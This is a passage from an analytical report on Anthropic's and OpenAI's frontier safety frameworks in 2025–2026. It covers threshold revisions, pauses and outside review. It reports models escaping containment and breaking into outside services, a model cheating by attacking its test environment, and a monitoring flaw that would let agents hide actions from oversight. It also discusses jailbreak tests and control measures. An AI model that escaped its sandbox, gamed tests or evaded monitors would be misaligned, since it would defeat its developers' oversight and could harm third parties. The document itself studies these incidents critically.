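Anthropic decided whether its own models had crossed a threshold. Under the 2023 text, the board approved the tests in advance, and a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversaw the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on risk. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic describes these governance rules as similar to the earlier ones.

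### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 changed

In October 2024 Anthropic changed how it decided whether a model had crossed a risk threshold. The 2023 policy had relied on tests named in advance, with a buffer meant to give warning while a model would still need a sixfold scale-up to become dangerous. Version 2.0 dropped both and required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed, as NASA had done until the eve of Challenger's launch. But no single test result now counted as a breach, so the decision depended more on the judgement of whoever weighed the case.

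Version 2.0 also changed the response to a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Under the 2023 policy, such a model would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and speed up its preparations. The company had concluded that this ability, at the level it originally set as the limit, did not call for ASL-3.

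Anthropic also widened the exception for competitors. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent measures, which was much more likely than an extreme emergency. In that case it promised to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

With the new version, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short during the first year:

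- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy.
- It left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests.
- It did not design the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But version 2.0 relaxed the rule for two of them, doubling the interval between tests to six months and removing the buffer.

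Version 2.1, from March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, but the promise had been the main protection against reaching a threshold with burdensome requirements before anyone had defined it. The same version split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

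### ASL-3 in May 2025: safeguards without proof of a breach

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had not required Anthropic to protect its model weights against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new footnote extended this exemption to every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state.

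Anthropic argued that the biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but the timing invites suspicion, because the company activated ASL-3 later that month and did not say in its changelog whether it could have met the older requirement. As with JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model, the stricter rule should have stayed in force until outsiders had reviewed the change.

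Anthropic activated the safeguards without having shown that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its announcement of version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In cases like this, it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

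This is good evidence that a commitment made in advance can work. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, including classifiers, which are separate AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. It says the policy pushed it to develop these methods and showed its growing staff why they were important. This fits Kydland and Prescott's argument that people who expect a limit to hold prepare for it. But the activation did not test whether Anthropic would accept a long pause, because the safeguards were ready and, in the company's words, came at "reasonable costs".

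*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that for 11 months Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover exchanges with the company's contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February.

### Version 3.0 drops the general pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing it would have obliged the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and to explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched its previous model.

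Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and the obligation attached to it. It replaced the two AI research thresholds with a single one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic had previously used this measure for AI R&D-5.

The new version also removed the language that implied a pause whenever Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. It kept the ASL-3 protections as a commitment but turned stronger future measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations alone. They include a security level, defined by the research organisation RAND, that would protect model weights from theft by states.

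In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. The goals are not binding, but the company publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. The Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it has not released, and explain why the benefits justify that danger.

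The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the trust normally see it only afterwards, but they must also approve it if Anthropic's case for proceeding depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models. The extra approval is sensible because a company under pressure to keep up will find that argument tempting.

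Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if it both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the AI research threshold, and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they cannot block a model. They receive an almost complete copy of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

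### What the appendix on competitors still promises

Version 3.0 has an appendix with three commitments, two of which include a delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
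| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay its own highly capable models until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

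One careless competitor close behind is enough to prevent either delay. Yet developers are most likely to cut corners in that situation, and Anthropic expects it to occur. The appendix also reverses the effect of uncertainty. In 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could not show that a model was safe. Under the appendix, it continues unless it has clear or strong evidence about companies whose work it mostly cannot see. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

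### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development. It also argued that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

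Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. The zone of ambiguity undermined this hope, because a company unsure whether its own model is dangerous makes a weak case to others. Governments had also moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. California, New York and the European Union began to require published safety frameworks, which Anthropic counts as a success of its policy, but safety policy had made little progress at the federal level.

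Finally, a single company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. RAND had judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

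Williams and Freund report another reason, the pressure on testing that Karnofsky described, where the company has an incentive not to declare a breach if the consequence would hurt it. Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and said its biggest change was the move away from an implied duty to pause.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that it did, and that many people had relied on the promises in important decisions. Williams and Freund partly agree, saying that many readers thought the pause commitment was binding, despite the exception for competitors, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They think dropping it makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because this would previously have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps a regulator's attention. They also worry that other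 developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports.

Even so, they came to view the change fairly positively. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They saw three options for Anthropic:

- keep the commitment and pause when it applied, falling behind the others
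- keep it and use the exception for competitors
- drop it and explain why

They favour the last because using the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. But version 3.0 leaves the same temptation, since the company may still justify going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, and it no longer makes pausing the default, as the exception would have.

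Under its own rules, Anthropic did not break the commitment. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, it changed the text before declaring that a model needed the higher safeguards, and it kept the protections it already had. But the critics are right about the substance. A commitment protects people by giving them confidence that the company will keep it even when doing so is difficult. Anthropic kept this one while compliance was manageable and withdrew it when it expected the next steps to be much harder. Employees, governments and competitors now have less reason to believe its next commitment, including the delays promised in the appendix.

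### Four revisions by July 2026

Version 3.1 in April clarified that the research threshold referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. It also confirmed that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it, but added no new requirement to pause.

Later that month, version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny a little by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

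In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help an expert team cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model crosses it if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise need, and harm comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough. The new threshold therefore requires a more capable model but includes less destructive weapons.

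Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic had previously promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance, whom it had described as a check on excessive redaction. It now promised to share them with at least 200 people, citing its growth and the sensitivity of the material. In exchange, it had to disclose publicly whenever it redacted something.

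The same version changed the research threshold again. The threshold would no longer count as crossed if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace of progress stayed steady. Anthropic reasoned that there would then be no particular reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

### How Anthropic defines a doubling of AI progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross the research threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, where AI's contribution to research is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

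The normal rate is what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Progress must also be twice as fast as the best pace the company sustained without such help over at least three model generations.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year. Together they multiply the effective scale of a model by 9. At double the rate, a year's progress multiplies it by

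$$9^2 = 81,$$

and not by 18, because each year's gain multiplies the last.

### November 2026: the threshold crossed by forecast

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

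In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

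METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic had revised the threshold's definition only a week earlier. Its reasoning was sound, but it should not have been the only party to approve a change to a limit it was so close to reaching.

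Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which required an S-1 prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus. On 26 October the company said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

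METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three days later. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

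These figures fall on both sides of the limit, so this threshold was now in the zone of ambiguity too. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders could not settle the question, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

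On 10 November, in a second amendment to the S-1, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its general pace of improvement and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the announcement, which concerned a trend rather than a single model.

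### What crossing the threshold required

At this threshold the policy commits Anthropic to a set of plans:

- ambitious research projects on security
- complete records of critical AI development work, which AI systems search for threats
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
- an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes
- Risk Reports on all of this, with external review

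The first four were already on the roadmap in February, and Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Crossing the threshold therefore added little to what the company had already said it would do.

Even the external review may not follow immediately. A full review is mandatory when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic had declared a trend driven by future models. METR's review of the August report shows that Anthropic was willing to invite outside review before this rule required it. But METR published its review almost three months after the report, too late to influence any decision the report had supported by then.

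The appendix on competitors could still require a delay, because it covers highly capable models that Anthropic will "imminently develop". For the delay to apply, the company would need clear evidence that it was safely ahead, or strong evidence that all its close competitors had their risks under control. It seems unable to meet the first condition. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI, and made clear that it would not slow down alone, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

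As of 12 November, Anthropic had responded by saying that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. The policy did not require a pause in training, internal use or release.

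Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold, AI R&D-5, called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. Without them, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its exception for competitors.

The November declaration does support one of the defenders' arguments. Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare its most serious research threshold crossed, while the measurements were still disputed. This would have been much harder if the declaration had stopped its training runs. An early warning is valuable when another body can act on it, but no regulator had a duty to respond to this one. The OCC similarly had no duty to respond when JPMorgan reported its breaches.

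## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic crossed its threshold in November 2026 without stopping any work. Ten weeks earlier, OpenAI had declared a breach of the top level of its own policy. OpenAI twice halted important parts of its training between July and October, for days or weeks at a time, and it alone decided when each pause began and ended.

### High and Critical models

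OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

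The rules for cyberattacks show how the two levels differ.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
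| During development | OpenAI must protect the model with strong security, and must guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company | OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Before release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of misuse | The same, for the greater danger |

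A Critical model needs safeguards during development because it could do great harm without reaching a customer. Someone could steal it, or it could attack OpenAI's own systems, including the monitoring meant to contain it.

The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which it can do by writing them down. A separate rule requires the safeguards to work, but OpenAI judges whether they do. The 2025 text describes security practices and sample safeguards only for High models, and it sets no standard for judging the safeguards on a Critical model. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

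The April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework was still in force when a model reached the threshold in 2026, and OpenAI appears not to have replaced it by early December. In May 2026 the company published a separate document on its legal obligations in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

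### Who declares a breach and who can overrule it

OpenAI sets some test scores in advance as "indicative thresholds". A model that exceeds one may have reached the High or Critical threshold, but the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, weighs all the evidence before deciding whether it has. The group can conclude that the model has reached that threshold or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work or tests by outsiders. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group can conclude that the model has not reached the High or Critical threshold in question.

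The group also advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the full board can reverse a decision, but leadership can act without prior approval from either.

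The same process governs changes to the framework, so the chief executive can approve a launch, accept its risks and approve changes to the rules the launch must satisfy. Campos and colleagues want an adviser who makes no risk decisions, and the Safety Advisory Group partly fills that role. But its members depend on the chief executive, whom they advise, for reappointment.

### The clause on rivals

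OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

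When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, since it still requires OpenAI to have better safeguards than the rival, but that requirement is easy to meet if the rival has almost none. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous model is available, a second may seem to add little risk. The Frontier Model Forum's warning about many small additions applies here.

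The requirement to announce the change is the best part of the clause. It partly meets METR's condition for such exceptions, although METR also wanted the developer to admit that its scaling was no longer safe. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts on what became its first Critical model.

### July and August: the first stops

Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and got into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

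OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model tries tasks, often using software tools, and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring.

On 6 August, while this work was under way, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced a pause in internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. Work that met the requirements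 could continue.

OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release of its Astra model, according to an official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios said this might be the first time a leading AI developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. It contrasted the delay with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its general pause commitment.

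On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause was over, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff studied smaller ones. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Fortune reported that other research and customer products continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

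OpenAI also described a new rule for its monitoring system. If the system flags a likely violation of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is presumptive escalation on a small scale. Uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas in most of the cases described so far it let work continue. The rule governs single runs, but management still decides whether to continue developing a model.

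OpenAI gave no total figure for the cost of these measures. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Outsiders cannot work out how long the safeguards delayed Astra because OpenAI had not announced a release date for it.

### September: a Critical rating and a release

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model. In separate expert tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened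 operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI doubted the test, so it ran a harder one and accepted the result, which is a sound way to handle a disputed measurement. JPMorgan's traders instead responded to doubts about their limits by discounting the old measure before they had a better one.

On 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. In the same post that rated Astra Critical, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, it shipped the model on 3 September, which was 27 days after the first announcement.

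OpenAI left the strongest cyber functions out of the general release. A small group of testers would get them first, and other defenders would follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The limits had drawbacks for the public as well as for OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that they would also prevent some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. The safeguards could also interrupt customers' ordinary tasks by mistake.

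The evidence for the safeguards was substantial but incomplete. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. Under the framework, staff should set a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard, but the post gave none, so readers could not tell whether 91.5% was comfortably or barely enough. Classifiers and account monitoring would catch some of the remaining attempts, but the post did not estimate how many.

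### Late September: a wider halt

On 20 September an OpenAI research model left a restricted training environment. Five days later the company announced that it had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

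The conditions for resuming were somewhat more specific. OpenAI would first check that its fixes worked and complete further tests in which attackers tried to defeat them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It would not resume training the model involved, but planned a new run with more work on alignment, so it gave up at least part of what it had spent on the old one.

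Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident and six after the announcement. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the exercise also helped other companies. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

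The halt did not stop OpenAI from releasing models it had already trained. Four days after announcing it, the company released another model with a Critical cyber rating, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). The release was consistent with the halt if the danger lay in the training environment and the released model had adequate safeguards. But OpenAI kept selling new products during its broadest pause, which made the pause much easier to bear.

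### What the framework required and what managers chose

OpenAI's posts tend to present all these steps as one response. The framework's text explains only some of them.

| Event | Required by the framework | Chosen by managers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | A review of the safeguards, since there was evidence that they had not worked as expected | Stopping work that used tools or executed code; pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks |
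| Critical capability not ruled out, 7 August | Extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecast that Astra would become Critical | Treating uncertainty as enough reason to act; deciding which Astra work to pause; announcing it at once |
| Slower training, 18 August | Continued safeguards for Astra | Keeping the largest run on hold; asking for stronger evidence of alignment before resuming |
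| Critical rating, 1 September | A halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards; sufficient safeguards during development and before release | Judging the safeguards sufficient; withholding the strongest functions from most users |
| Research model leaves its environment, 20 September | A review of the safeguards, and sufficient ones for any Critical model in development | Suspending training, evaluation and tool use; abandoning the affected run; deciding when to restart |

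The broadest pauses followed incidents, though OpenAI's framework didn't require a pause after an incident. Its thresholds are based on what a model can do, as measured in tests. A model's escape from its environment is more direct evidence of danger than a test score, but under the framework it crossed no limit and set no deadline. Davis-Besse's licence had a similar gap, since it limited the leak rate but not how often workers had to clean acid off the air coolers. OpenAI could close its gap with a rule that stops comparable runs after any escape until an outside team has checked the repair.

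Development of Astra also never fully stopped under the Critical halt. OpenAI treated it as possibly Critical from 7 August, which triggered stricter controls, but gave it the formal rating only when the safeguards were ready. By the time the halt applied, OpenAI therefore already had grounds to end it. The framework should state whether "cannot rule out" counts as a breach. If it does, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra on 7 August until it had a Critical standard. If it does not, OpenAI can delay a halt by delaying the formal rating.

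Managers did more than the framework required in several places, as the kind of floor Amador and colleagues describe is meant to allow. But such a floor protects people only if those it restrains cannot lower it. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision may well be needed, given the missing Critical standard. The company could reassure outsiders by keeping the 2025 requirements in force until an independent reviewer has compared the two versions.

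### Did the framework work?

OpenAI believes that it did. The company wrote on 7 August that the framework had guided it through a transition in 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology, and that it was applying the same principle to Astra. The record supports this in one important respect. OpenAI defined the Critical cyber threshold before any of its models came near it, then used the same definition, almost word for word, to rate Astra in September 2026 and declared a breach. Anthropic, by contrast, had changed or removed thresholds as its models came close to them, and JPMorgan had changed its value-at-risk model.

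OpenAI also told the public quickly, within about a day of concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability. With a major release approaching, it must have faced something like the pressure on testing that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

Shakeel Hashim had made the opposing case in April about an earlier model, GPT-5.5. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, he wrote that the public was "at the mercy of a private company grading its own homework". He argued that the model might or might not be safe, but that neither OpenAI nor any other developer should decide.

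This criticism applies less to OpenAI's judgement that Astra was Critical than to its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. The Critical rating went against the company's immediate interest, since it brought delay, restrictions and attention from politicians. People can reasonably give it more credit for that reason, though a Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is. The judgement about safeguards let OpenAI release the model, so it needed outside confirmation much more. OpenAI had promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but under the framework their findings could only inform the decision.

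There is direct evidence that OpenAI's own checks missed weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to Reuters. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

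A nuclear operator that exceeds a safety limit needs the NRC's permission to restart, whereas OpenAI did not need anyone's permission in August or September. That does not show that OpenAI restarted too early, and the exercise with AI agents suggests that it took the September repairs seriously. But because the company could choose how long to pause, outsiders can infer little about how it would behave if the repairs took a year.

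The threshold for AI research may be the hardest test. Under the framework, self-improvement is Critical if an AI agent does research better than any human scientist. It is also Critical if a model brings about a generation's improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (OpenAI gives four weeks as an example), and keeps up that pace for several months.

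The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls this threshold too permissive, noting that OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase in speed while Anthropic's equivalent requires a doubling. It adds that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months count as several. In the safety report for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outsider had evaluated. The essay proposes halting development when an independent body finds that a model's "time horizon" has reached two months. METR uses this term for the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

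The objection about measurement is persuasive. The Next Web reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own. That figure doesn't show how close the company is to a fivefold increase in progress, because much of the machine work may add little. The proposed replacement, a time horizon, would be easier to check, but it describes what a model can do on a set of tasks, and progress may depend more on computing power than on those tasks. Using it as a warning that triggers outside review would still be better than relying on a threshold whose main terms are undefined.

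### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI shares Anthropic's worry about slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that the company "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. The Next Web reported that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared standards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common ways of reporting incidents.

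The most specific proposal came on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for continuing to build more capable AI while placing "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They accept that competition between companies drives progress and that countries want the most capable systems, but they want people to keep control of their own future.

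The post's first principle is that the limits should change over time. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they could loosen as developers become more confident in their safety methods and as human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman reason that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The second principle is that moving past each successive threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

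Shared safety checks would extend the logic of the Preparedness Framework to every leading developer, with the burden of proof on those who want to continue. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common rules. If every developer had to pass the same check, stopping would put each of them at less of a disadvantage, and there would be little need for OpenAI's clause on rivals or Anthropic's appendix on competitors.

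OpenAI suggests perplexity as one shared measure of progress, alongside other tests. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reported that Pachocki had urged rivals to adopt it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then over a passage of $N$ pieces

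$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity takes little computation to track throughout training, so a limit on it could trigger an automatic stop.

Perplexity tracks general ability and is a weak indicator of any particular danger. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in the summer, can make a model much better at using tools or attacking computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more dangerous. Developers would also have to agree on the test passages and how to divide them into pieces, and keep them out of their training data. Perplexity would work best as an early trigger for slower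 and more specific tests.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a comment that shares the title of OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). His criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which would restrain developers if they adopted it with fixed thresholds and independent checks. It is fairer to the first, because a limit that loosens as developers grow more confident could rise with their ambitions. OpenAI has not yet proposed a figure for the first threshold or explained how a developer would pass the check.

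## What other AI developers' frameworks say happens at a threshold

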